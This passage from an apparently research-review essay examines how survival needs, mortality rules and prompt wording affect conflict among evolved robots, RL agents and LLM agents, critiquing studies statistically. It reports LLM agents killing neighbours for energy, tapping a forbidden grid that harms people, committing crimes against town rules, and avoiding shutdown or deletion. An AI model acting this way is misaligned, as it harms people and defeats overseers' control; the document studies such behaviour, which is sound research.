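One solution is to keep the reward the same for all agents and build the bodily need into the rules of the environment. Every agent gets 1 point per apple, but some have batteries that run down, and they stop moving when the batteries are empty. Those agents have a reason to recharge because they can't collect apples while stopped. Recharging is a means to a goal that both groups share, like the chess robot's need to stay plugged in. The reverse arm is just as useful. Its agents receive homeostatic rewards, but an empty battery never stops or kills them. Any difference between that arm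 and the full version, which has both the rewards and the impairment, would come from the impairment rather than the motive.

*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) describes a simulation that explicitly rewards fighting. Its agents belong to tribes and have health scores. The winner of a fight gains 1 point of health, which counts as a reward of 1, and the loser loses 1 point. The designer first tried rewarding combat only indirectly, found the results less interesting, and added the direct reward to encourage fighting. Because agents are rewarded directly for winning, their fights can't be evidence that health or injury causes conflict.

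### Robots that evolved to share

Evolution offers a way to produce helpful agents without writing a partner's welfare into their reward. According to Hamilton's rule, a costly act of help spreads when

relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper.

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule in realistic simulations of small wheeled robots. Eight robots pushed food items to a wall, and each robot's 33 genes determined how it moved and whether it kept the credit for its food or gave it to the other seven. Robots that earned more credit left more offspring. The experiment combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of the credit a robot gave up by sharing to the credit the others gained, and ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination.

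Sharing became nearly universal whenever relatedness was greater than the ratio of cost to benefit, and almost disappeared whenever it was smaller. The robots had the same bodies in all 25 treatments, so bodies can't explain the differences in sharing. Like Yoshida and Man's agents, though, these robots could only share or keep, and could not injure a competitor.

Yoshida and Man's coupling weight plays the same role as relatedness. A High Possessor passes food to a Low Partner because the partner's gain of 2.94, multiplied by the weight of 0.5, is greater than the possessor's expected loss of 0.29. Selection produced the tendency to share in Waibel and colleagues' robots, whereas Yoshida and Man built the weight into their agents.

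When robots have no such tie, having a body can even make them less likely to help. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots without memory evolved in pairs. Robots paired with clones of themselves helped often. Those paired with unrelated robots helped less when they could see their partner than when they couldn't, so they were actively avoiding it. One reason is that collisions often harm robots, a risk that a bodiless program able to help at a distance would not face.

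*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a similar test with weapons. Its agents would forage, fight and reproduce, and their rewards would depend on the success of agents that share their genes. The paper suggests, without having tested it, that under scarcity agents might cooperate only if they share more than half of their genes, and that others would probably learn to attack each other.

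### Mortal agents that can fight

Some simulations let agents with needs and finite lives harm one another. Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2003), in *The Role of Social Control Systems in Conflict Resolution*, used SimWorld, a simulated plain where agents search for food, use energy and reproduce. Each agent had a fixed disposition from 0 (fearful) to 1 (aggressive). When two agents met, "asocial" agents stayed to fight with a probability equal to that number. "Social" agents also sensed the opponent's disposition and became less likely to fight if the opponent was more aggressive than they were. Fights continued until one side retreated, and each round used up energy.

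In populations of a single type, agents that always fought had about a third as many survivors as the other types, averaged over 40 runs. In mixed populations, nearly twice as many social agents survived as asocial ones. Sensing aggression and fear helped because it let an agent give up early in a fight it would probably lose.

SimWorld shows how aggression affects the survival of agents with vulnerable bodies, but it doesn't test whether having such bodies changes how aggressive agents are. Scheutz and Schermerhorn fixed each agent's disposition and switched off mutation, so the harm from fighting couldn't make a line of agents more peaceful. They counted survivors, and every agent could starve, so there was no group without that vulnerability for comparison.

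*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that could evolve to attack each other. The agents need energy, water and biomass. They age, lose health and die permanently, and a killer can eat what its victim was carrying. They have no reward function, but those that collect enough resources can produce a mutated copy of themselves. The largest populations exceeded 60,000 agents.

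This design avoids putting needs into a reward. Two of its side experiments changed how vulnerable the agents were. The standard attack takes 10 points of health, enough to kill any agent. When Bejjani and colleagues cut the damage to 5 points, agents evolved to attack much less often. Agents also attacked less often when the researchers gave newborns 1 point of health instead of 5 and halved the rate of healing. They suggest this was because frail newborns had to concentrate on finding food.

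Agents attacked less when attacks were weakened, which made agents harder to kill, and also when newborns were given less health. The results therefore don't fit a simple rule that vulnerability increases violence or reduces it. Weaker attacks made killing less worthwhile, but lower health probably didn't make killing easier, since a standard attack would have killed newborns outright at either health level, and kills per attack hardly changed. Each setting had only four runs.

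Bejjani and colleagues did not compare their agents with immortal ones. Their experiment could be rerun with attacks that take the victim's resources but leave it alive. If agents still evolved to attack as often, the resources gained would be enough to explain the attacks.

Sight, another bodily component, also strongly affected conflict in one of their worlds. Agents that could see up to four squares away averaged 0.015 attacks per step, against 0.032 for blind agents. But they killed an average of 0.73 victims per attack, against 0.31. They therefore killed slightly more per agent, although counting attacks alone would make them look half as violent.

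#### Fear, company and a control that went wrong

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) let the rewards evolve. Each newborn learned its behaviour from scratch, but inherited from its parent how rewarding it found food, movement, and the sight of prey or predators. Both species could starve or die of old age, and predators ate prey. The prey had no weapons, so the study can show whether prey sought or avoided each other, but not whether they would have fought.

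When predators had larger mouths and so caught prey more easily, the prey found predators more unpleasant and each other more attractive. When food was scarcer, more of the prey found the sight of each other unpleasant. The prey were mortal in both cases, but a shared threat favoured grouping while competition for food favoured keeping apart. One weakness of the food comparison is that Kanagawa and Doya kept only runs without extinctions, which were 5 of 6 at the lowest food supply but 5 of 13 at the highest.

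They also replaced the predators with fixed pits that took 10 units of energy from any agent that touched them. In all five surviving runs, agents evolved to find the sight of pits rewarding rather than frightening, apparently because uneaten food collected around the pits.

The pits were meant to isolate the effect of being hunted, but they also changed where the food was and made the danger less deadly. A hazard that moved around and killed as often as the predators did, but didn't pursue the agents, would isolate that effect better.

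## What do survival simulations with language models show?

An experimenter can make a reinforcement-learning agent hungry by changing its reward. A language-model agent gets no reward while it acts, so the experimenter usually writes its energy level into the prompt and programs the simulated world to enforce what the prompt describes. Most survival simulations with language models therefore combine functional embodiment, because the agents can die, with narrative embodiment, because they read in the prompt that they can.

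Masumori and Ikegami built a world of this kind for *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). Agents live on a 30 × 30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put or sending a message uses 1, and reproducing uses 150. An agent that steps on a food source gains 50. Each agent sees only the 5 × 5 area around itself and can read the notes it wrote during the last three steps. Agents can give each other energy or attack each other. An attack kills the victim and transfers its energy to the attacker.

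The prompt sets no goal, but each agent learns from it that if its energy drops below zero, "you die and are removed from the world", and that it can "attack and kill other agents" nearby to get their energy. At every step, the agent also reads how many steps it has survived and which agents have attacked it. It then describes its thoughts and feelings and fills in a form with an optional line for naming a victim.

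In a large population with food on the grid, only GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked, and GPT-4o shared energy far more often than it attacked. The high attack rates the study is cited for come from a much smaller test.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side, with 20 units of energy each, in a simulation where food never appeared. An agent that stayed put would last about 20 steps. Killing its neighbour at the start would roughly double that, but the agent would still starve. The agents received information only about the squares around them, so they couldn't rule out finding food elsewhere. In many trials they searched for food together until both starved.

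GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%. None of the other five models attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. With the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." added to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

In a separate experiment, an agent was told to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. In one condition the route crossed poison, and the prompt included a warning that stepping on it would soon be fatal. The control condition had a safe route. The table converts the main published percentages into numbers of trials, assuming six trials per condition. Its sharing figures come from the version without the "game" sentence.

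| Model | Attacked | Attacked with the "game" sentence | Shared energy | Obeyed when the way was poisoned | Obeyed when it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
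| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

In their summary, Masumori and Ikegami report attack rates above 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o attacked that often. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they also count among the larger models, never attacked. They also write that Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked only when the "game" sentence was present, which contradicts their own figures.

### How much can six trials show?

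Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but their figures imply six per condition. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which fits either six trials or twelve, and the amounts of sharing rule out twelve. In three conditions, agents shared in 16.7% of trials. The average number of shares in these conditions was 0.5, 0.333 and 2.83, with standard deviations of 1.22, 0.816 and 6.94, each about 2.45 times its average. One non-zero value among six gives this ratio (√6 ≈ 2.45), but no combination of whole numbers from twelve trials gives the first two pairs of figures.

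GPT-4o attacked in 5 of 6 trials, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 99.6% for its attack rate. For a model that attacked in none of its six trials, the interval still reaches about 46%, so a zero in the table doesn't establish that the model is peaceful.

The effect of the "game" sentence is also uncertain. GPT-4o attacked in five of the six trials without the sentence and one of the six with it. If the sentence made no difference, all 924 ways of distributing six attacks among the twelve trials would be equally likely. In 37 of them, at least five attacks fall in the trials without the sentence, and in another 37, at least five fall in the trials with it. A difference at least this large would therefore occur by chance with probability 74 / 924, a *p*-value of about 0.08.

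The evidence for a difference between models is somewhat stronger. Comparing GPT-4o's 5 out of 6 with Claude Sonnet 4's 0 out of 6 in the same way gives *p* ≈ 0.015. But this pair was chosen after the results were known, from the 28 possible pairs among eight models.

No condition removed death while keeping the shortage, so more trials would narrow these intervals but wouldn't show that mortality caused the attacks. Such a condition could make an agent that ran out of energy stand still until the trial ended, and the prompt would describe that rule instead of death. There was also no two-agent trial with plenty of food. The larger simulation had food, but it differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much of GPT-4o's attack rate came from scarcity.

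### Instinct, imitation or a guess at the task

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts. They cite what agents wrote before attacking. One agent wrote that taking its neighbour's energy might be the only way to survive, then sent the neighbour an apology.

A character in a story might also say those words. A language model trained on many accounts of starving castaways could produce both the attack and the apology by continuing the story in a familiar way. A third possibility is that the model inferred that its task was to stay alive. This would be a reasonable guess, because the model had no stated goal, a falling energy level, a warning about death and a form that offered an attack at every step. A model that made this guess would attack even if it had no tendency to preserve itself in other settings.

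Even if the drop after the "game" sentence is real, it doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o attacked because it treated the danger as genuine, and attacked less once it thought it was playing. But the sentence also changes what kind of story the model is continuing and what its instructions seem to require. The rules of the world stayed the same, so the sentence can't have caused the drop by changing the agent's actual risk of death.

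The paper reports comparable behaviour in preliminary runs that replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or plain "attack", but it gives no figures. This makes it less likely that the word "kill" caused the behaviour. But the agents still read that they could die and that attacking would get them energy, so most of the prompt's suggestion to attack remained.

The disagreement is about whether one general tendency to stay alive explains what a model does in different situations, which is narrower than the word "instinct" implies. Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival-minded reasoning from human writing, which is close to the imitation account, and they leave open whether the models have formed goals of their own.

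The table gives some reason to doubt that a survival drive explains the models' behavior. If models differed mainly in how strongly they wanted to survive, those that killed for energy should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but other models don't. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku disobeyed in four of six poison trials and never attacked, while Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked in half its trials and went through the poison for the treasure every time. Training against doing harm may have held Claude 3.5 Haiku back, and Gemini-2.5-Pro may follow instructions more strictly than the others. Both explanations are plausible, but a survival drive hypothesis that needs a different qualification for each model predicts very little, and the samples are too small to test the qualifications.

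The poison experiment is better controlled than the two-agent trial because it includes a condition without the danger. Three models obeyed in six trials when the way was safe but in only two when it was poisoned, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. But avoiding the poison need not come from a wish to live. Models that obeyed every time advanced about 6.7 squares on average when the way was poisoned, against 12.7 to 14 when it was safe, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure could have held back because it foresaw that it couldn't get there if it died, just as the coffee robot can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off. The task also involved no other agent, so the experiment has no direct bearing on conflict.

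*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation in which the prompt for selfish agents stressed their own survival and reproduction but didn't call for violence against each other. When resources were scarce, one selfish agent treated another as its most dangerous competitor and attacked it in the second step. The victim never hit back, and a coalition of agents with moral prompts later killed the attacker. This is one episode, but the attacker's choice of victim fits the view that a few words can lead a model to add its own detailed assumptions about who its enemies are. A separate experiment is needed to measure how far the description of a body has this effect, apart from any rule behind it.

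### An invitation to fight that had little effect

In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, a study of kinship rather than mortality, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues (2026) included an explicit statement about aggression in the prompt. If language models simply acted on whatever a prompt suggested, this statement should have a large effect.

Each simulation began with 50 agents running on GPT-4o-mini. They gathered sugar, used some of it every step and died when it ran out. Each agent had a number between −1 and 1, which its offspring inherited with small changes. Agents were told in their prompt that a greater difference between two agents' numbers made them more aggressive towards each other. An agent could attack a neighbour, and the loser died and the winner took all its sugar. The agent with more sugar almost always won, but agents weren't told this and couldn't see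 how much sugar their neighbours had.

The marker explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether agents attacked. The average difference in markers was 0.645 when an agent with adjacent neighbours attacked and 0.606 when it did something else. With tens of thousands of decisions, even that small gap is statistically significant. So the prompt's wording didn't automatically control this model's behaviour, which is evidence against the simplest version of the obedience account. The evidence doesn't transfer directly to GPT-4o, because GPT-4o-mini hardly fights in either study and made no attacks in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent trials.

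Moroni and colleagues also varied the average sugar per square across six levels, from 0.5 to 3, with ten random seeds for each setting. Attacks fell from about 4–5% of decisions where sugar was scarce to 2–3% where it was plentiful. One would expect scarcity to increase attacks, but the effect is small and noisy. Because the measure counts attacks as a share of all decisions, it depends on how often agents have a neighbour to attack as well as on their willingness to fight. It also includes some attacks with no target.

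The attack rate is lower, about 1.2%, if we count only the occasions when an agent stood next to another. Agents attacked most often, 2.6% of the time, when they had over 100 more units of sugar than their neighbour. The rate was 0.8% when they had slightly less sugar and 1.5% when they had over 100 units less. Desperation may explain the 1.5% rate, but it can't explain why agents attacked most often when they had much more sugar than their neighbour.

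Moroni and colleagues suggest that agents behaved as if they could estimate an opponent's strength. A simpler possible explanation is that each agent had information about its own reserves and attacked more often when they were large. Attackers would then usually have larger reserves than their victims without having estimated anything. However, older agents typically had large reserves but attacked less often than young ones, which is hard to square with this explanation.

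The agents also passed up most opportunities to gain by attacking. Moroni and colleagues calculated when an agent with full information would have expected to gain more from attacking than from foraging. GPT-4o-mini attacked on 1.41% of those occasions and on 1.03% of the others.

Moroni and colleagues came close to testing a component of embodiment by varying how much sugar agents used per step. They drew this amount at random for each run, between 0.5 and 2 units, and examined its effect on survival but not on attacks. Their data might therefore already be enough to test whether agents that use more sugar attack more on equally rich land, though vision also varied randomly between runs, and higher use makes sugar scarcer on the same land.

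### Raising the cost of staying alive

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied how much food agents needed to survive. Sixteen agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared a 9 × 9 grid, where they could gather, trade, rest, train or attack. Each agent used between 2 and 7 units of food per turn, depending on the run, and died when it had none left. The food supply was the same in every run.

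| Food used per turn | Attacks | Trades | Turns played | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 76 and 85 | 11 and 12 | 60 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 63 | 12 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 61 | 29 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 39 | 16 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

The number of attacks fell steeply as survival got harder, mostly because fewer agents were acting over fewer turns. Pasichnyk counted 648 actions at the easiest setting and 201 at the hardest. Attacks made up 12–13% of actions at the easiest setting and about 9% at the hardest, so the agents were roughly as violent per action in both.

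Pasichnyk's main claim is that cooperation peaks under moderate pressure, based on a single run in which agents used 5 units per turn and trades rose to 29. The two runs at the lowest consumption rate agreed closely, but they don't show how much the number of trades would vary between runs at 5 units per turn.

These results don't support the idea that agents become more aggressive when they need more to keep running. They are only weak evidence against it, because a hungry agent had little to gain by attacking. An attack cost one token, a currency separate from food, and did damage, but the rules Pasichnyk lists gave the attacker no food. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, by contrast, a killer took all its victim's energy.

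Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked dozens of times in Pasichnyk's simulation even when food requirements were at their lowest, which is also surprising given the earlier study. Neither of the Claude models that Masumori and Ikegami tested attacked in the two-agent trials, although the agents were about to starve. The models, rules and prompts all differed, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but we clearly can't generalise from the first experiment that Claude agents don't attack.

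In one further run, Pasichnyk let agents reproduce and send messages, and they made no attacks. He credits competition for mates, rather than the threat of starvation, with eliminating aggression. He compares this run with one in which agents used the same amount of food per turn, but the new run also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and extra actions, any of which might have affected the result.

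In *The Energy Society*, five small language models use energy for every token, or fragment of text, that they generate. They gain energy by answering exam questions, and an agent with none left stops acting until another donates some. In the standard version, larger models use more energy per token. When the researchers set the same low rate for every model, no agent ran out. Setting a low rate comes close to removing death, but it also made energy abundant, so any change in behaviour could have come from the end of the shortage rather than from the absence of death.

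The agents' instructions had a much clearer effect than the threat of shutdown. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated in the standard version. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, 29% of one agent's actions were donations, and some donors ran out of energy. The shutdown rule was the same under both goals.

The researchers also added a form of sabotage that used little energy and made one job worthless to everyone. Agents used it only four times across all the runs. This offers limited reassurance, because sabotage gave the saboteur no energy in return, so it did not directly help an agent told to stay active and maximise energy.

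### Switching the threat off

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to including a condition without death. Nine models played repeated social dilemmas against scripted opponents, in settings such as two firms deciding whether to violate their users' privacy. In half the conditions, the simulation ended early if the agent's payoff fell below a threshold, while in the others it continued. The same game was therefore played with and without a threat of termination, which was not the case in any of the simulations on a grid.

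Backmann and colleagues found that some models responded to the threat of termination, but the factors they single out as strongly associated with moral behaviour are the type of game, certain moral settings and, for some models, the opponent's behaviour. Across the moral settings, the share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% to 76.3% depending on the model. The choices were between cooperating and cheating, so the experiment did not measure attacks. An agent could avoid termination by earning more, so one that cheats more under the threat may be responding as it would to any other penalty for a low score.

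*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) took the opposite approach, always keeping the possibility of death but sometimes removing the need to act to avoid it. Four copies of a model each used 1 unit of power per turn and had to last 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden electricity grid, and were told that tapping the grid would harm people in hospitals and homes. At the medium and high resource levels, every agent began with enough power to survive without taking any more.

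Qwen-2.5-72B tapped the grid an average of 31.3 times per run when power was scarce and 19.7 times, about 63% as often, when it had plenty of power from the start. Most of its harmful behaviour therefore can't have been necessary for survival. Scarcity made a significant difference for five of the eleven models, while the other six behaved much the same at every level of scarcity. The victims were people outside the simulation, so the results are better evidence of what models will do for resources than of fights between agents.

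Mohammadi and Yavari then gave a simulated conscience to two of the models that had used the forbidden grid most. After an agent used the grid, its prompt described high "cortisol" and strong guilt. Under scarcity, Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of forbidden use fell from 69% to 15%, although its power needs and risk of death had not changed. A text description can therefore greatly alter behaviour that looks like a response to a physical threat.

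### The same needs with different models

Researchers can also judge how much agents' needs matter by keeping those needs fixed and changing the model. In Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, ten agents lived in a virtual town for up to about two weeks and had to earn energy to survive. They were able to commit theft, violence and arson, but the rules forbade all three. The company ran five of these towns with identical roles and starting conditions, changing only the model.

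The Claude Sonnet 4.6 town recorded no crimes, and all ten of its agents survived. The Gemini 3 Flash town recorded 683 crimes. The Grok 4.1 Fast town reached 183 in about four days, and Fortune (2026) reported that all its agents were dead by then. The GPT-5-mini agents were as mortal as the agents in the other towns, but they did not fight and committed only two crimes. They also failed to do what was needed to survive, and all of them were dead within a week.

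The agents' needs were the same in every town, so those needs alone can't explain the differences between towns. The figures for each town come from one run, which Emergence AI chose as representative of several, and the company says it isn't making causal claims about the models. It also found that Claude agents committed crimes in a fifth town where they lived among other models, so a model's crime rate in one town is a poor guide to how it behaves when it lives with different models.

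All eight models in Masumori and Ikegami's study have since been superseded, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the two-agent trial with models from 2026. The attack rates in the study are for particular versions of GPT-4o and Gemini from 2024 and 2025. When Anthropic gave agents incompatible orders, the result was mostly force or stalemate with one generation of Claude and mostly truces with the next. We therefore have no good reason to assume that a current model would attack its neighbour as often as GPT-4o did, or as rarely as Claude Sonnet 4.

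## Does telling a language model that it has a body give it one?

Most survival simulations combine a rule that enforces death with a prompt that describes it. The prompt alone doesn't give an agent a body in the sense used here, because an agent described as mortal can keep acting if the environment accepts its moves whatever happens to it. But the description can change how the agent behaves, so an experiment has to separate that change from the effect of the rule.

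Suppose each agent on the grid has a counter that starts at 20, falls by 1 each turn and rises when the agent eats. The experimenter chooses what to call the counter and whether an agent stops for good when its counter reaches zero. The table uses invented numbers to show how many runs out of 100 contain an attack.

| | An agent at zero stops for good | An agent at zero carries on |
|---|---|---|
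| The counter is called "life energy" | Narrative and functional embodiment: 45 | Narrative embodiment only: 40 |
| The counter is called "account balance" | Functional embodiment only: 20 | Neither: 10 |

The name "life energy" adds 40 − 10 = 30 attacks without the rule and 45 − 20 = 25 with it. The rule adds 10 attacks when the counter has the financial name and 5 when it has the bodily one. An experimenter who ran only the top-left and bottom-right versions would find a difference of 35 attacks and might attribute all of it to mortality, although most of it came from the name.

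### How an agent finds out about the rule

A language-model agent responds only to the text it receives. If the prompt leaves out what happens when a counter reaches zero, the two versions in each row give the agents the same text until a counter runs out, which can't happen before turn 20. Any earlier difference between the versions is due to chance, so an experiment with 15-turn runs can't detect an effect of the rule.

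An agent can prepare for death only if it knows it can die. The experimenter could tell all the agents that an agent at zero takes no further turns, but this would be false in the right-hand column. An agent there could discover this as soon as a counter ran out, either by reading that its own life energy was −3 and still being asked for its next move, or by seeing a neighbour at zero walk away. It might conclude that starvation is harmless, that the program has a bug or that somebody is testing it. In the left-hand column, only the survivors would see the rule confirmed, because an agent that has stopped receives no more text.

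Ending every run on turn 19 would hide the missing rule, but the experiment would then measure only the effects of wording and belief. To measure the rule's effect, the experimenter can tell each group the truth in similar words. One group is told that an agent with a balance of zero "takes no further turns", and the other that it "continues as before". Comparing the groups estimates the combined effect of the rule and knowing about it, which is probably what most people mean when they ask how mortality affects behaviour.

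### Penalties that exist only in the prompt

Language models respond to descriptions of bodily states even when no rule gives those states any effect. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) gave nine models a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. All nine chose 3 in all 50 control runs. The researchers then added that choosing 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain", rated from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and a lower number when it was severe. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain whatever its intensity.

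A model that avoids pain at every intensity may be reacting only to the word. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested for this by including a rank of 0, at which the prompt still mentioned the penalty but described it as absent. They replaced pain with events that could happen to an AI system, such as shutdown, deletion or loss of computing power. Claude Opus 4.1 took the 3 points when the rank of deletion was 0 and gave them up at every higher rank, so the word "deletion" alone can't explain its choices.

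GPT-4o behaved differently when the penalty was shutdown. According to the curve that Mikaelson and colleagues fitted to its choices, it took the 3 points only about 10% of the time even at rank 0, so a mention of shutdown may have been enough to deter it. Of the 48 combinations of eight models and six kinds of penalty or reward, 26 showed no detectable trade-off, so the effect of such words depends heavily on the model and the event.

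A model might also avoid deletion because it expects to score more points in later rounds, although the original prompt didn't mention any. Mikaelson and colleagues added a sentence to tell the model that this was the final round, and concluded that its choices didn't fit a pure strategy of collecting points. This test had only 10 runs per rank, compared with 50 in the main one. These games show that wording can change choices without any rule, but they can't show that bodily wording causes conflict because they had no second player.

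### One sentence can change several beliefs

The phrase "life energy" refers only to a counter, but a model that reads it may expect its neighbour to be dangerous, treat the text as a survival story, attribute human motives to itself, or suspect that it is being tested. Any of these could lead it to attack.

Survey researchers have the same problem with people. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, gave it a formal statement. Let *Z* be the wording, with *Z* = 1 for one version and *Z* = 0 for the other, and let *B* be a person's beliefs about background features of the scenario. The two versions are information equivalent if, for every person,

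*B*(*Z* = 1) = *B*(*Z* = 0).

Random assignment doesn't guarantee that a description changes only the belief it is meant to change, because people who learn one fact tend to update their beliefs about others that usually go with it. Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons, and randomly described it as either a democracy or not a democracy. They then asked about ten background features, including the country's wealth, main religion and trade with the United States ten years earlier. In the basic version, all ten beliefs differed between the two groups. People told that the country was a democracy imagined it as richer, more Christian and more closely tied to the United States.

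The same could happen on the grid. In another invented example, suppose that bodily wording leads to attacks in 20 more runs out of every 100, and also raises the agents' estimate of the chance that their neighbour has attacked before from 10% to 40%. If each 10-point rise in that estimate causes attacks in 4 more runs per 100, the 30-point rise accounts for 12 of the 20.

Some changes in belief are part of the effect being tested. An armed neighbour is more dangerous to agents that really can die, and recognising this is one way mortality affects their behaviour. But mortality doesn't imply that the neighbour has attacked before, so the experimenter needs to keep that belief equal between the groups.

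#### Shoppers who imagined the rest of the shop

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found a similar problem in language models. They had GPT-4o-mini act as a shopper and offered it 40 products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. They also asked it to fill in the price it had paid last time and the price of a competing product. Both answers rose with the current price, so changing one price also changed the situation the model assumed.

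Gui and Toubia also asked people about the same products. As prices rose, people bought less, but the simulated shoppers first bought more and then less. Gui and Toubia attribute the error to an ambiguous prompt. "The price is $8" could mean that somebody set the price at random or that the shopper happened to find it at $8. In ordinary life, a high price usually comes with other differences.

Their remedy was to describe the random assignment in the prompt, which reduced prediction errors by between 1% and over 60%, depending on the model. However, the new prompt also told the model to be an expert predicting a customer's behaviour, whereas the old one told it to be the customer, and this change of role may have contributed to the improvement. The remedy also suits a different purpose, since Gui and Toubia wanted to predict people's choices and could check the predictions against a survey.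 A test of embodiment studies the model's own behaviour, which may change if the model is told about the experiment.

### When the prompt names the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) measured how much naming an experiment can change a language model's responses. It covers 41,904 trials of seven classic psychology experiments, two of which didn't work as tests of a language model. In half of the conditions, the prompt named the experiment, and in the other half it presented the same task as routine work. Bose also compared textbook versions of the experiments with versions built from invented content, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

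In one experiment, scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about line lengths. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, none of the three models tested followed them. When the prompt named it, gpt-oss-120B followed them 83.3% of the time, often stating the right answer before giving the wrong one. In the version with invented content, the rate was 39.2%. Naming the experiment hardly changed the two Llama models' answers.

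In another experiment, people tend to prefer a safe option when the outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. How often gpt-oss-120B chose the safe option differed between the two descriptions by 2 percentage points when the prompt didn't name the experiment and by 62 when it did. The difference was 79 points with an invented scenario, so the model can't simply have been repeating the textbook figures. But Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

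The prompt named the experiment, so these results don't show that a model recognises an experiment when it isn't named. The model may have treated the name as an instruction to produce the expected result. Bose suggests giving a task the wrong name to see which experiment's result the model produces, but hasn't yet tried this.

A single sentence about personality could also dominate the results. Describing gpt-oss-120B as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others changed the effect from 62 points to −32. In an experiment on returning favours, the model agreed to every costly request when described as warm and cooperative and to almost none when described as sceptical, whether or not the other party had done it a favour. Bose counts that experiment as a failure because it measured only the effect of the personality sentence. Other results did not depend on the wording. No combination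 of names and personalities made the model continue a bad project just because it had already spent money on it.

A prompt that describes an agent as a creature that fears death would carry the same risk as these personality sentences, because it nearly states the behaviour under test. The "game" sentence in Masumori and Ikegami's trials may also have served partly as an instruction.

Bose's results also show why experimenters should record refusals separately. In an experiment on favouritism, gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between two groups. When the prompt named the experiment and used the textbook groups, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a personality sentence and about 2% of the time with one. Bose's software at first filed these refusals as unreadable answers because they contained curly apostrophes. On the grid, an agent that refuses to take part in violence hasn't made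 a peaceful move, and discarding its run would leave a different mix of agents in each group.

### Controls for wording and what they cost

The simplest control is to replace "life energy" with a more neutral name, such as "account balance", though no ordinary name is completely neutral. An account balance may suggest debts, contracts and theft. A meaningless name such as "counter K" avoids those associations but may make the model treat the game as a puzzle. Bose found that invented content can change how a model uses information. When gpt-oss-120B estimated a familiar quantity, a misleading number in the prompt had no effect, but when the quantity was invented, the model gave almost exactly that number as its answer.

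If the bodily version contains an extra sentence, the other version needs a placebo sentence of the same length in the same place. An experimenter could match "You have a body that can be damaged" with "You have a badge that can be scanned". Position matters because models may give early and late text different weight, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes. A placebo controls for added text, but it may introduce its own associations, as a badge does by suggesting a workplace with rules.

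*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) describes a fuller design with four groups of prompts. One group had no added text, and another included irrelevant invented research papers. The other two also included papers making a claim about one variable, with opposite claims in the two groups. For embodiment, one claim could be that agents in this world can be damaged, and the other that they can't. Comparing the two would show whether the direction of the claim changes behaviour, but this design doubles the number of bodily conditions, and even the denial brings up the idea of damage.

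Using several paraphrases makes the result depend less on one choice of words. Suppose attack rates vary between equally good wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An experiment with one wording then has an error of about 10 points from this source, however many runs it includes. With ten wordings, the error falls to 10 / √10, or about 3 points. The paraphrases take work to write and check, because rewording can easily change the meaning. For example, "you can be injured" suggests an attacker more strongly than "you can wear out".

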